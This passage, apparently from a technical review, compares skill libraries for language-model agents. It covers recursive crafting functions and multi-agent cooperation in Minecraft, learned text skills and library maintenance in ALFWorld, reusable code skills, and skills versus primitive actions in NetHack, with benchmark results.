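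The combat tasks demand more of the model because it has to choose the equipment. Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA-3-8B with MineMA-8B, a version they fine-tuned on more than 390,000 questions and answers from a Minecraft wiki. They also ran Voyager with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The table totals the successes across tasks.

| | Voyager, GPT-4o-mini | Odyssey, LLaMA-3-8B | Odyssey, MineMA-8B |
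|---|---|---|---|
| One monster (8 tasks) | 18 of 24 | 37 of 64 | 58 of 64 |
| Several monsters (3 tasks) | 5 of 9 | 3 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Cooking and animal husbandry (2 tasks) | 1 of 6 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Average model calls per successful fight | 19 to 100 | 6 to 20 | 9 to 15 |

The two LLaMA versions used the same library, so the gap between them comes from the fine-tuning. It may have helped the model choose better equipment or follow the required output format more reliably. The comparison with Voyager is less clear. Odyssey with MineMA won more of the fights against a single monster and needed far fewer model calls. Voyager won a larger share of the fights against several monsters, but it had only nine attempts.

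Liu and colleagues also let the agent explore freely. In one run, it collected 37 kinds of item in 80 model calls. They consider this comparable to Voyager with GPT-4, which they did not run. When they removed the library and asked the 8-billion-parameter model to write programs as Voyager does, it mostly failed to write code that ran. This agrees with the *MindForge* tests of Voyager with small models.

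### One function for 790 items

Odyssey has a separate skill for each product. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft*, replaced this arrangement with a general function, `obtainItem`, which can collect more than 790 kinds of item. It looks up whether the game requires mining, crafting or smelting to get the item, then calls the matching function. In simplified form:

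```
obtainItem(count, item):
  mining:    no suitable tool?      obtainItem(1, tool)
             mine the item
  crafting:  too few ingredients?   obtainItem(shortfall, ingredient)
             craft the item
  smelting:  too little material?   obtainItem(shortfall, material)
             prepare furnace and fuel, smelt the item
```

The call `obtainItem(1, "iron_pickaxe")` sets off the whole chain from the table above.

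Li and colleagues describe the recipes as a graph with an arrow from each ingredient to its product. If one crafting step uses $r$ units of the ingredient and yields $n$ units of the product, the arrow has the weight

$$\phi = \frac{r}{n}.$$

Two planks make four sticks, so $\phi = 1/2$, and by that ratio the two sticks for a pickaxe would take one plank. But the game only crafts whole batches, so a working program has to round up to two planks.

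The order of the steps can also cause errors. Suppose the program for making a wooden pickaxe turns a log into four planks and confirms that it has the three it needs. It then finds no sticks and uses two planks to make some. Only two planks are left, so crafting the pickaxe fails. The published pseudocode checks each ingredient once and does not go back to the earlier ones, so a working version needs to handle this case. A model that plans for itself can make the same mistake, but in a shared library both the mistake and its repair affect every agent that calls the function.

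Li and colleagues measured the benefit of recursion by running a single agent with and without it on the five goals that Liu and colleagues had used. The agent used Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model. The table gives average times in minutes.

| Goal | Odyssey | `obtainItem` | Li and colleagues' agent without recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Wooden tool | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 (80% success) |
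| Stone tool | 1.5 | 1.4 | never |
| Iron tool | 4.4 | 4.7 | never |
| Diamond | 6.5 | 6.2 | never |

The agent reached every goal in every run with recursion, but without it never made a stone tool, which takes eight correct decisions by the count above. This is strong evidence that recursion helped this model in this harness. It doesn't show that language models in general need recursion, since Voyager made iron tools with GPT-4 and no built-in recipe graph.

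A call to `obtainItem` can run for several minutes, so the model in Li and colleagues' system keeps planning while a skill runs and can stop it if something more urgent comes up.

### MINDcraft's 47 commands

The 47 commands of MINDcraft, the platform that White and colleagues used to study cooperation, leave more of the planning to the agent. A typical command collects a number of blocks, crafts or smelts an item, or walks to another player. Fourteen commands only return information, such as the inventory or nearby blocks. The agent requests this information when it needs it, which keeps irrelevant details out of its prompt.

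White and colleagues chose this level for practical reasons. Playing with mouse and keyboard had required specially trained networks. Writing Mineflayer code avoids that but exposes the model to syntax errors and the library's quirks. They wanted to measure how well agents work together, so they tried to prevent failures unrelated to cooperation. The harness also adds worked examples of commands to the prompt, choosing those most similar to the current conversation.

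If no command fits, the model can call `!newAction` with a description of the task. The harness then prompts the model to write JavaScript using a set of supplied functions, and runs the program. The model receives the output and can correct its code. This is useful for building, because a list of ready-made commands could hardly cover every shape.

MINDcraft also has code that works out prerequisites. Its `!getCraftingPlan` command compares a recipe with the agent's inventory and returns a plan as text, but the model has to carry out each step with further commands. For a bookshelf, the plan may list the missing logs, sugar cane and rabbit hide, then the steps for making planks, paper, leather, books and finally the shelf.

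| | Who works out the prerequisites | Who starts each step |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The model, with help from error messages | The model's program |
| MINDcraft, with `!getCraftingPlan` | Supplied code | The model, one command at a time |
| Odyssey and `obtainItem` | Supplied code | Supplied code |

### When agents have to cooperate

White and colleagues tested cooperation with the MineCollab benchmark. In its cooking tasks, a team prepares dishes in a world that contains all the ingredients. In the crafting tasks, each agent starts with different materials and the team must combine them into one item. In the construction tasks, agents share a blueprint but hold different building materials. The agents talk in pairs, and in larger teams they switch between conversations.

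The cooking and crafting scores below are the share of tasks completed. The construction score measures how closely the building matches the blueprint.

| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

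All of these models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The bottom row shows how much training on an interface can matter. White and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on the 70-billion-parameter model's better runs, and it then did better at crafting than the larger model.

Larger teams did worse. In cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Agents duplicated each other's work, lost track of who had which ingredient and competed for the same furnace. In some construction tasks, one agent placed a layer of stone and another removed it.

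Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding agents helped in their system. Three agents gathered the materials for diamond armour and crafted it in 13.7 minutes on average, compared with 28.3 minutes for one. Teams of five defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in 5 of 12 attempts, and teams of ten in 11 of 12. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Several agents can shoot at a dragon without exchanging anything, and an agent with `obtainItem` can gather every ingredient itself. MineCollab splits materials and knowledge among the agents so that they have to share them.

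White and colleagues then made communication harder by withholding plans. In some crafting tasks, an agent could not see the crafting plan, so its partner had to explain the steps. In the cooking version, called Hell's Kitchen, an agent that had to bake a cake might receive the recipe for a baked potato, while its partner had the cake recipe. They report that performance fell by more than 15% when agents had to communicate detailed plans. The detailed results, converted here from percentages into numbers of tasks, are more mixed.

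| Model | Crafting, full plan | Crafting, partial plan | Cooking, no agent blocked | Cooking, one blocked | Cooking, both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 14 | 3 of 11 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 5 of 14 | 4 of 11 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned | 6 of 14 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

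Across the four models, success fell from 50% to 45% in crafting, and from 60% to 46% in cooking when both agents lacked their recipes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in both settings, but GPT-4o had its best cooking result when both agents were blocked. With six to fourteen tasks per cell, one task can shift a result by 7 to 17 percentage points. Having to explain a plan seems to make cooperation harder, but there are too few tasks to tell by how much.

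The transcripts show more clearly what goes wrong. In one crafting task, two agents running on LLaMA 3.3-70B had to make a campfire. Andy knew the plan and had the sticks, while Jill had the coal. He announced that they could now make the campfire but never asked her for the coal. Jill, who could not see the plan, thought they needed charcoal and set out to make some.

Supplied planning code can cause similar confusion. In another task, Andy had four planks and two books, and Jill had the third book they needed for a bookshelf. `!getCraftingPlan` counts only the caller's own inventory, so the plan it returned to Andy included finding sugar cane and rabbit hide for another book. The agents divided up the search for logs and sugar cane instead of pooling what they had. The command works well for a player working alone, but here the model had to account for Jill's book itself.

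### Planning moved into the code

Liu and colleagues turned off recursion for one group of Odyssey's tests, eight farming and cooking tasks meant to measure planning. The model then had to arrange the preparatory steps itself, such as making a bucket before milking a cow. Each model had five attempts at each task.

| Model | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 |
| MineMA-70B | 31 |
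| MineMA-8B | 24 |
| Qwen2-7B | 11 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5 |

MineMA-8B hoed farmland in two of five attempts and milked a cow in one, although the prompt told it to make the hoe and the bucket first. Liu and colleagues did not repeat these tasks with recursion on, so the exact gain is unknown. But a library that handles the preparatory steps removes much of the difference between strong and weak models on these tasks, and it would raise the scores of models that plan badly.

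The drawback is that these skills do things in a fixed way. The lookup behind `obtainItem` assigns each item one method of getting it, and the function checks only the agent's own inventory before it starts. If a chest beside the character is full of iron ingots, `obtainItem` will still go mining unless the model first calls a different skill to open the chest. To use such a library well, a model has to identify when the standard method is a poor choice, and it has little information for doing so if the interface hides the steps.

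A recursive library also depends on someone knowing the rules beforehand. Li and colleagues catalogued thousands of dependencies between Minecraft items. They argue that the method would carry over to other environments and that new items require only an update to the dependency graph. This is plausible where the rules are fixed and public, as Minecraft's recipes are. In a world that nobody has catalogued, the agent has to discover the prerequisites from its own failures, as Voyager did when it learned from the game's feedback that it needed two more sticks to make a shovel.

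## Written advice as skills, and the upkeep of a growing library

An agent that learns a rule by failing can store it as written advice (a text skill), which is easier to produce than working code. In *Skill1* (2026), Shi, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to write, choose and follow such advice in ALFWorld.

ALFWorld is a text-based simulated household. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks from a list of possible actions, such as "take plate 1 from countertop 1". There are six types of task: putting away one object, putting away two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away.

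### Learning to write and use advice

A skill in Skill1 consists of a strategy and a description of the situation it fits. In one task, the agent had to heat a plate and put it in the fridge. Stove burners do not heat plates in ALFWorld, but the agent can only find this out by trying. Afterwards it wrote down that the burners had failed and the microwave had worked, and described the lesson as useful for heating objects with a microwave. In a later task, the agent had to heat a plate and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved this lesson, went straight to the microwave and finished in six actions, the fewest possible.

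The model goes through the same three stages in every task:

1. **Selection.** The model writes a one-sentence search query. An embedding search like Voyager's finds the five skills with the closest situation descriptions. The model ranks them, and the harness puts the top strategy into the prompt.
2. **Use.** The model reads the strategy and acts for up to 50 steps.
3. **Distillation.** The model reviews the attempt and writes a new strategy and situation description. These enter the library only if the attempt succeeded.

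The lesson about the plate also included the microwave's location, countertop 2, which was correct for only one kitchen. The prompt warns the model that past lessons may be outdated and that it should use them only if they match what it observes.

All three stages share one piece of feedback, the result $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the use stage, the reward is simply $r$, which also trains the search query. For selection, the harness keeps a running average of results for each skill $s$:

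$$U(s) \leftarrow 0.95\,U(s) + 0.05\,r.$$

The model's reward for ranking is higher when its ranking more closely matches the order of these averages. For distillation, the reward is $r$ minus the highest average among the five retrieved skills, so successes bring the most reward on tasks where the library has been weak. The reward for a success is 0.1 if the highest average is 0.9, and 0.6 if it is 0.4.

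The distillation reward depends on how the attempt went, not on what the model wrote about it. A clear lesson and a muddled one receive the same reward if both follow a successful attempt with the same five candidates. The difference becomes visible only when later attempts use the lessons.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. They compared the full system with reduced versions of it and with GRPO and GiGPO, which train a model without a library. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, and GiGPO is a later variant.

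| Method | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Skill1 | 97.5% |
| Skill1, storing full records of attempts instead of written lessons | 92.4% |
| Skill1 without the selection stage | 91.8% |
| Skill1 without its library | 80.9% |
| GiGPO, no library | 90.8% |
| GRPO, no library | 77.6% |

The comparison with 80.9% is the most informative because both versions used the same model and training budget. The library helped most on tasks with more steps to get wrong. Without it, success fell from 99% to 71% on heating tasks and from 96% to 66% on tasks with two objects, but only from 100% to 97% on putting away a single object. GiGPO's result, which Shi and colleagues took from earlier work, suggests that better training can produce much of the same gain without a library.

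The library also grew quickly, reaching its limit of 5,000 skills by training step 100. Each step took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with GRPO. Once the library is full, Skill1 removes the skill with the lowest $U(s)\log n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the model has selected it. This favours frequently selected skills, although Li points to a benchmark in which agents used their skills often but benefited little.

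### Two skills for heating a plate

A growing library will collect skills that look alike. Suppose an agent's new task is to heat a plate, and its library contains one lesson that recommends the microwave and another that recommends the stove. The second lesson could come from an attempt in which the agent tried both appliances but left the microwave out of its summary.

| | Microwave skill | Stove skill |
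|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the task, from the search | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Success rate when the agent reads it | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A search by relevance alone returns the stove skill, because its description is slightly closer to the wording of the task. The agent then wastes steps at a burner and may run out of time.

*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds each skill's past results to the search. By default, a skill's score is 0.4 times its relevance plus 0.6 times its average result. The microwave skill now scores 0.86 and the stove skill 0.57, so the better skill ranks first.

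This works only if each skill has its own record. Skill1 updates the averages of all five retrieved skills, although the agent reads only one. If the search always returns these two together and the agent reads each of them half the time, both averages approach 0.65. The scores become 0.71 for the microwave and 0.72 for the stove, and the worse skill again ranks first. SELM has a similar problem because it puts three skills into the prompt and credits all of them with the result.

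As another safeguard, SELM tests every revised library on separate tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. Hu and colleagues did not use ALFWorld, but this check mattered in their spreadsheet tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.3% of tasks without skills and 56.5% with SELM. When they removed the check, it solved 42.5%, no better than with no library. In another run with a smaller model, doubling the library from five skills to ten left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when SELM added two skills and lowered its rating of four.

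SELM moves failed skills to a "graveyard" and prevents new skills from reusing their names. Without the graveyard, accuracy on the spreadsheet tasks fell to 50.4%. But SELM blocks only the name, so the same bad advice could return under a different name.

### Measuring what each skill contributes

Separating the microwave skill's record from the stove skill's requires comparing attempts with and without each of them. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a system called TrackRL. GRPO already makes the model attempt each task several times. TrackRL decides at random, separately for each retrieved skill, which of these attempts receive it. The estimated contribution of a skill in one group of attempts is

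$$d = \frac{c^+}{n^+} - \frac{c^-}{n^-},$$

where $n^+$ attempts with the skill produced $c^+$ successes, and $n^-$ attempts without it produced $c^-$. If three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four without it, $d = 0.5$. TrackRL averages these differences over many groups, with more weight on larger and more evenly divided ones. It also discounts older results, because the model keeps changing. Since each comparison uses a single task, a skill can't look good merely because the search returns it for easy tasks.

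Even this method works less well when skills are near-duplicates. If two skills contain the same good advice, withholding one changes little while the other is still in the prompt, so both appear useless. TrackRL therefore rejects a new skill that is too similar to one in the library or to one it has removed as harmful.

A contribution near zero can also mean that the model has learned the skill's advice and no longer needs it. TrackRL checks for this by measuring "mastery", the model's success rate when it does not receive the skill. It calculates mastery only for skills that advise on a whole task, since success without a tip about a single step may have many other causes.

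| Evidence | What TrackRL does |
|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Keeps the skill and continues testing |
| The skill clearly lowers success | Removes it permanently |
| The skill adds nothing, and the model reliably succeeds without it | Retires it, but allows a similar skill to return |
| The skill raises success | Keeps it |

In one case, mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while the skill's contribution stayed at zero, and TrackRL retired the skill at training step 39. It removed another at step 91 after estimating that the skill lowered success by 11 percentage points. A third skill was still adding 7 points after 310 comparisons. Such clear cases were rare. TrackRL removed most of the discarded skills because the library was full and they had shown no benefit.

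Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the skills. They tested the trained model on ALFWorld with and without access to the library.

| Training method | With skills | Without skills |
|---|---|---|
| TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| TrackRL, never removing a skill | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| GRPO, no library | not applicable | 58.6% |

The model trained with TrackRL did better than the GRPO model even without skills in its prompt, so it had retained something from them. The version that kept every skill did worse than GRPO once it lost access to them, which suggests that it had come to rely on having them in the prompt. A version that estimated only the combined value of the skills reached 61.7% with skills. Part of the gain over GRPO may come from the knowledge of GPT-5.6-Luna, which GRPO did not use. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the skills,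 TrackRL reached 68.8% and 65.6%.

### Skill technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that work today and cause trouble later. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies the term to skill libraries. A skill may work on its own and still make the library worse because it duplicates another skill, produces output that the next skill can't use, or has no check on its result. Fixing one failed task leaves these defects in the library for the next task.

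SkillOps describes every skill with a "contract" that lists the conditions for starting it, the operation it performs, its output, a check on that output and its known failures. The first two parts resemble the initiation set and internal policy of an option. SkillOps then connects the skills in a graph with four kinds of link:

- A dependency link means that one skill's output supplies something another skill needs.
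- A compatibility link means that the output also has the right format.
- A redundancy link joins skills with the same starting conditions and output.
- An alternative link joins skills that reach the same goal in different ways.

For example, a skill that heats a mug depends on one that finds it. If the finding skill returns "on the desk" but the heating skill expects an object name such as "mug 2", the two have a dependency link but no compatibility link. SkillOps then adds an adapter, a small step that converts one format into the other.

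It gives each skill five health scores, which it also averages into a score for the whole library.

| Health measure | What SkillOps measures | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Share of recent task calls that used the skill successfully | Retire a little-used duplicate |
| Redundancy | Size of the group of interchangeable skills | Merge them and keep the most useful |
| Compatibility | Share of dependency links with matching formats | Add an adapter |
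| Failure risk | Share of runs that fail | Restore missing parts or rewrite the operation |
| Validation gap | Whether the skill lacks a check | Add one |

Most repairs follow fixed rules, so maintaining 2,000 skills costs less than a cent in model calls. The rules find duplicates by looking for identical content and copy missing checks from matching skills. These rules would miss the microwave and stove skills, whose texts differ. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can overlook duplicates in meaning.

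Seven existing agents were tested with the same library before and after repair to measure what maintenance adds. The largest gain was 2.9 percentage points, for an agent that searches by keywords and embeddings. Another agent, which repairs skills during a task, gained 2.5 points. The other five gained between 0 and 1.1 points. Agents that rely on search probably benefit most because they have few other safeguards against a bad skill in the search results.

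SkillOps also has its own planner, which matched 79.5% of the household plans, compared with 70.6% for the best rival. Much of this lead came from details about each task's objects and destinations that only SkillOps had. When Song and colleagues gave the rival planner the same details, it also reached 79.5%. When neither planner had them, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the rival 70.8%.

These percentages are not comparable with Skill1's 97.5%. Song and colleagues counted a plan as correct only if it exactly matched a stored sequence of actions, rather than running it in ALFWorld, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure. The skills came from SkillsBench, which Hu and colleagues also used and whose tasks are in areas such as finance and software engineering. It is unclear how much such skills help in planning a household task such as heating a plate.

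In a further test, the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000 and included more and more damaged copies. The search-based agent's score fell from 43.4% to 35.9%, while the score of an agent that uses a language model to rank the skills fell only from 51.0% to 49.4%.

### Links between skills

*SKILLGRAPH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to help put an agent's advice in order. The graph has three kinds of link between text skills, which show that one skill is a prerequisite for another, that a general skill can improve a more specific one, or that two skills often appear together in successful attempts. If the task involves heating an object, the search starts with general skills and heating skills, follows the links to related ones, and sorts the results so that prerequisites come first. The prompt might then contain advice on finding the object, picking it up, heating it and putting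 it away, in that order.

In SkillGraph, a successful attempt strengthens the links it used, and unused links gradually fade. If a skill has at least 20 uses and succeeds less than 15% of the time, SkillGraph stops retrieving it. If it has at least 10 uses and succeeds between 15% and 40% of the time, SkillGraph treats it as too broad and has a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, split it. SkillGraph also merges skills that share most of their neighbours. This could merge the two heating skills, since both come after picking up an object and before putting it away. But o3 would have to work out which advice is right when it writes the merged skill, because the shared neighbours don't show this.

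With the same base model as Skill1, SkillGraph solved 93.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.9% without the graph structure. The paper also reports 89.9% for SkillRL, an earlier system with an unlinked library, so the comparison may be between two different systems rather than a test of the links alone. Keeping the graph but removing the search that follows its links lowered success to 59.4%, far below the version with no graph. Similarly, SkillOps fell to 13.2% without adapters but only to 71.9% without any maintenance. Removing one part can break a system built around it, so these drops don't measure how much each part contributes.

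### When the library stores code

Advice and code differ most clearly in the operations an agent needs. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four operations for managing the Python skills they write.

| Operation | Stored code in SkillCraft | Written advice in Skill1 |
|---|---|---|
| Save | Store a function that has passed its checks | Store a lesson from a successful attempt |
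| List | Show the available functions | Search for the five closest lessons |
| Get | Return a function's code and description | Put the chosen lesson into the prompt |
| Execute | Run the whole function with new inputs | No equivalent |

A function passes intermediate results from step to step without sending them through the model, so the model processes fewer tokens and makes fewer decisions. But a model can ignore a written lesson that doesn't fit the situation, whereas code keeps running until it finishes or fails.

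SkillCraft's 126 tasks involve web services and files rather than a simulated world. They repeat the same kind of work for several items, such as looking up five dog breeds, which favours reusing skills. With a skill library, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 87% to 90%, and it used 79% fewer tokens on tasks it solved both with and without the library. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, improved from 72% to 86%.

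When skills called other skills, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79% and its token use more than doubled. In one example, a basic skill returned no temperament for a rare dog breed. The skill that called it crashed on the missing value, which stopped the larger skill compiling the encyclopedia. Even if every call works 97% of the time, a skill that depends on ten calls succeeds only about 74% of the time. Odyssey's composite skills were also deeply nested and reached their standard goals in every run, but people had written them for a game with fixed rules.

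The quality of the model that writes the skills also matters. On eight hard tasks, Chen and colleagues let four models use each other's skills. Skills written by Claude reduced every model's token use by 54% to 81%. With skills written by MiniMax-M2.1, the change ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase.

A comparison on 48 tasks raises doubts about how much of the benefit comes from storing skills. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work with single tool calls, with a skill library from earlier runs, or with scripts it wrote for one task and then threw away.

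| Method | Tasks solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 47 of 48 | 1.72 million |
| Skill library | 43 of 48 | 0.34 million |
| Throwaway scripts | 46 of 48 | 0.16 million |

The scripts used less than half as many tokens as the library and solved three more tasks. GPT-5.2 also saved more tokens with scripts, but solved 41 tasks with them and 43 with the library. Most of the reduction in tokens therefore seems to come from letting code carry out several steps at once, which an agent can do without saving the code for later use.

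## CodeHack: single actions, skills and both compared in NetHack

Most of the comparisons so far set one whole agent against another, or removed the library without adapting the rest of the agent. Cupiał and colleagues ran a cleaner test with CodeHack, a library of hand-written skills for NetHack that they released in September 2026. They gave the same models primitive actions only, skills only, or both. The skills never change during the experiments, so differences in results come mainly from which actions the model can choose.

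### What the interfaces share

CodeHack includes a runtime, software that tracks the game and carries out the model's choices. After every primitive action, it updates its memory of the dungeon level, including the squares seen so far, doors, known traps and places the character has visited. It also sorts the inventory by item type. Its route planner works on squares known to be walkable and penalizes those near monsters or traps.

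Every interface gives the model the same kind of text, with a map drawn in characters, the inventory and a summary of the remembered map. The runtime also handles primitive actions, as skills that last one step. A model with only primitive actions therefore sees what the other models see, but it can't use the route planner to walk somewhere.

The 78 skills fall into five families.

| Family | Examples |
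|---|---|
| Exploration and navigation | `explore`, `goto_room`, `descend_stairs` |
| Combat | `fight_melee`, `fight_ranged`, `engrave_elbereth` |
| Doors, terrain and special places | `open_doors_kick`, `leave_shop`, `dip_for_excalibur` |
| Items and equipment | `pickup_armor`, `wear_boots`, `examine_items` |
| Food, prompts and recovery | `eat_corpse_floor`, `pray`, `emergency_escape` |

Some of these names contain expert knowledge. Engraving the word "Elbereth" on the floor frightens most monsters, and dipping a long sword into a fountain can turn it into the magic sword Excalibur. A model that reads the list of skills is reminded of both tricks, much as if it had read written advice. The list of primitives contains only general commands, so part of the benefit of skills may come from these hints.

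Skill agents also see more of the game's history, because Cupiał and colleagues kept the number of turns in the prompt equal. The prompt contains the last five turns and the two most recent observations. Five turns may cover several rooms and a fight for a model that chooses skills, but only five steps along a corridor for one that chooses primitives.

### One call of `goto_room`

Suppose the character is standing in a corridor, 12 steps from a room it has already seen. If the model chooses `goto_room`, the following happens:

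1. The runtime starts the Python procedure with that name. The procedure finds the room in the level memory and plans a route.
2. The procedure sends one movement command to the game. The character moves one square, and the runtime updates its memory.
3. The runtime runs its "panic handlers", which are checks that can stop a skill. One of them, `lost_hp`, stops the skill if the character has taken damage. Another, `enemy_appeared`, stops it if a hostile monster has newly come within reach.
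4. If no handler stops the skill, the procedure sends the next movement command. This continues until the character arrives, the procedure finds no way forward or the game ends.

If a jackal appears after seven steps, `enemy_appeared` stops the walk and the model receives a new observation. The model might call `fight_melee` and then `goto_room` again. If nothing else interrupts, it makes three decisions in total, while the walk alone would take 12 with primitives.

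The handlers only determine when to stop, and the model then has to work out what to do next, so each interruption requires an extra decision. They also don't cover some dangers, such as starvation. Neither `lost_hp` nor `enemy_appeared` would stop a starving character from walking on.

The runtime also reports when a skill returns without doing anything, such as when the model calls `fight_ranged` with nothing to throw. SayCan, the kitchen robot system, gave its language model no such warning. CodeHack's message doesn't cover a skill that takes many steps without achieving its purpose.

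### Small levels first

Cupiał and colleagues first tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels with NetHack's rules. The model attempted each of seven tasks 32 times with primitives and 32 times with skills. In three tasks, the agent had to find a staircase among three, five or ten rooms. In a fourth, it had to find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur guarding the stairs. The three "Quest" tasks required exploring, fighting and crossing a river of lava.

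Skills raised the success rate on every task, by 55 percentage points on average. The rate rose to close to 100% on the three staircase tasks and from 28% to 97% on the wand task. On the hardest Quest task, which begins in a large maze, GPT-5 succeeded in a quarter of its attempts with skills and in none with primitives.

The staircase tasks are the most convincing evidence, because `explore` is a general skill that would be useful on almost any level. For the lava river, Cupiał and colleagues added seven skills to the library, including `freeze_lava_river` and `levitate_over_lava_river`. These names reveal much of the solution, so on the Quest tasks the skills give the agent part of the plan as well as a way to carry it out.

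### What a percentage of progress means

In the full game, the agents rarely got past the first few dungeon levels, so a count of wins would show nothing. The game's own score is not a good replacement, since an expert can win with a fairly low score. Cupiał and colleagues therefore also used a measure of progress that Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of game tests for language models, had derived from records of human play:

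$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_{\text{depth}}(d^*),\; p_{\text{exp}}(x^*)\big)$$

Here $d^*$ is the deepest dungeon level the character reached and $x^*$ is its highest experience level, which rises mainly through killing monsters. The two functions $p$ give the probability that a human player who has reached that level goes on to win. The starting point counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

A result of 2% therefore means that the agent reached a point from which people win about one game in fifty, not that it completed a fiftieth of the game. This measure probably overrates agents, because a character that runs down the stairs and dies on arrival gets full credit for the level. A person who reaches the same level has usually built up a stronger character on the way.

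Because the measure takes the higher of the two values, similar percentages can come from different kinds of play. Google's Gemma-4-31B made 1.45% progress with primitives, but its average depth was only 1.05, so it must have earned nearly all of that progress by fighting on the first level. For comparison, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* lists 1.57% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models it tested in 2024.

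### Fourteen models

The main experiment covered 14 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5. Each model played 64 games with each interface, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the cost. The character was always a human Valkyrie, a strong fighter. Games ended after 5,000 steps, or earlier if there were 150 steps without progress. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| | Primitives | Both | Skills |
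|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |

Skills nearly tripled progress. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% with primitives. The interface could matter more than the model, as Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, made 2.37% progress with skills, while GPT-5 made 1.78% with primitives. But results still depended on the model. With the same 78 skills, progress ranged from 0.23% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 4.64% for GPT-5.

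The average costs are a poor guide to a typical model's cost, because GPT-5 accounts for most of them. A GPT-5 game cost $50.41 with primitives and $6.44 with skills. Without GPT-5, the averages drop to about $0.80 and $0.14, but the relative saving only falls from 86% to 83%.

A few models used more tokens with skills. Gemma3-12B used about 780,000 tokens per game with skills and 140,000 with primitives. It never left the first level with primitives, so the limit on steps without progress probably ended many of those games early. Its lower token use with primitives is therefore not a sign of efficiency.

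### Offering both

On average, adding primitives to the skills seems to lower progress slightly and more than double the cost. The per-model results show a clearer pattern. Eight models could reason in writing before each decision, while the other six had to answer immediately. The averages for the two groups, calculated from the published figures, are as follows.

| Average progress | Primitives | Both | Skills |
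|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models that reasoned first | 1.03% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| Six models that answered immediately | 0.24% | 0.87% | 1.18% |

Adding primitives made almost no difference to progress for the models that reasoned first. The drop in progress came entirely from the six models that did not, such as Gemma3-12B, which fell from 0.89% to 0.13%.

The six are also older models, so the table alone can't show that reasoning is the cause. Better evidence comes from Qwen-3.5-4B, which was tested with and without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it made 1.80% progress with skills and 1.77% with both skills and single actions. These figures fell to 1.49% and 0.94% when it answered immediately. With both available, the model has to decide how closely to control the character as well as what to do next, and this seems to be harder without reasoning first.

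The additional cost arises because each primitive action the model chooses takes a whole decision, and simple acts often need several such actions. Throwing a weapon takes three: the throw command, the letter of the item and the direction.

### When no skill fits

Primitives are most useful when the skill library has a gap. In one of GPT-5's games with the mixed interface, for example, the character entered a vault, a closed room full of gold, and a guard ordered it to drop its gold. CodeHack has skills for dropping cursed items and unidentified potions, but none for dropping gold.

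At decision 480, GPT-5 called `explore`, which did nothing. It also opened and cancelled unrelated menus and stepped north and back. By decision 483, the guard was repeating his demand. GPT-5 then used the primitives `drop` and `$` to drop all 650 gold pieces, and walked east along the exit corridor. An agent with only skills could not have obeyed the guard. At decision 488, GPT-5 called `explore` again, and it worked.

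In another game, GPT-5 called `fight_ranged` against a gas spore, a floating creature that explodes when it dies. The skill failed with a message that the character had no ranged weapon, although there was a javelin in the inventory. GPT-5 threw the javelin with three primitive actions, killed the gas spore, walked over to the dropped weapons and used skills again to pick them up.

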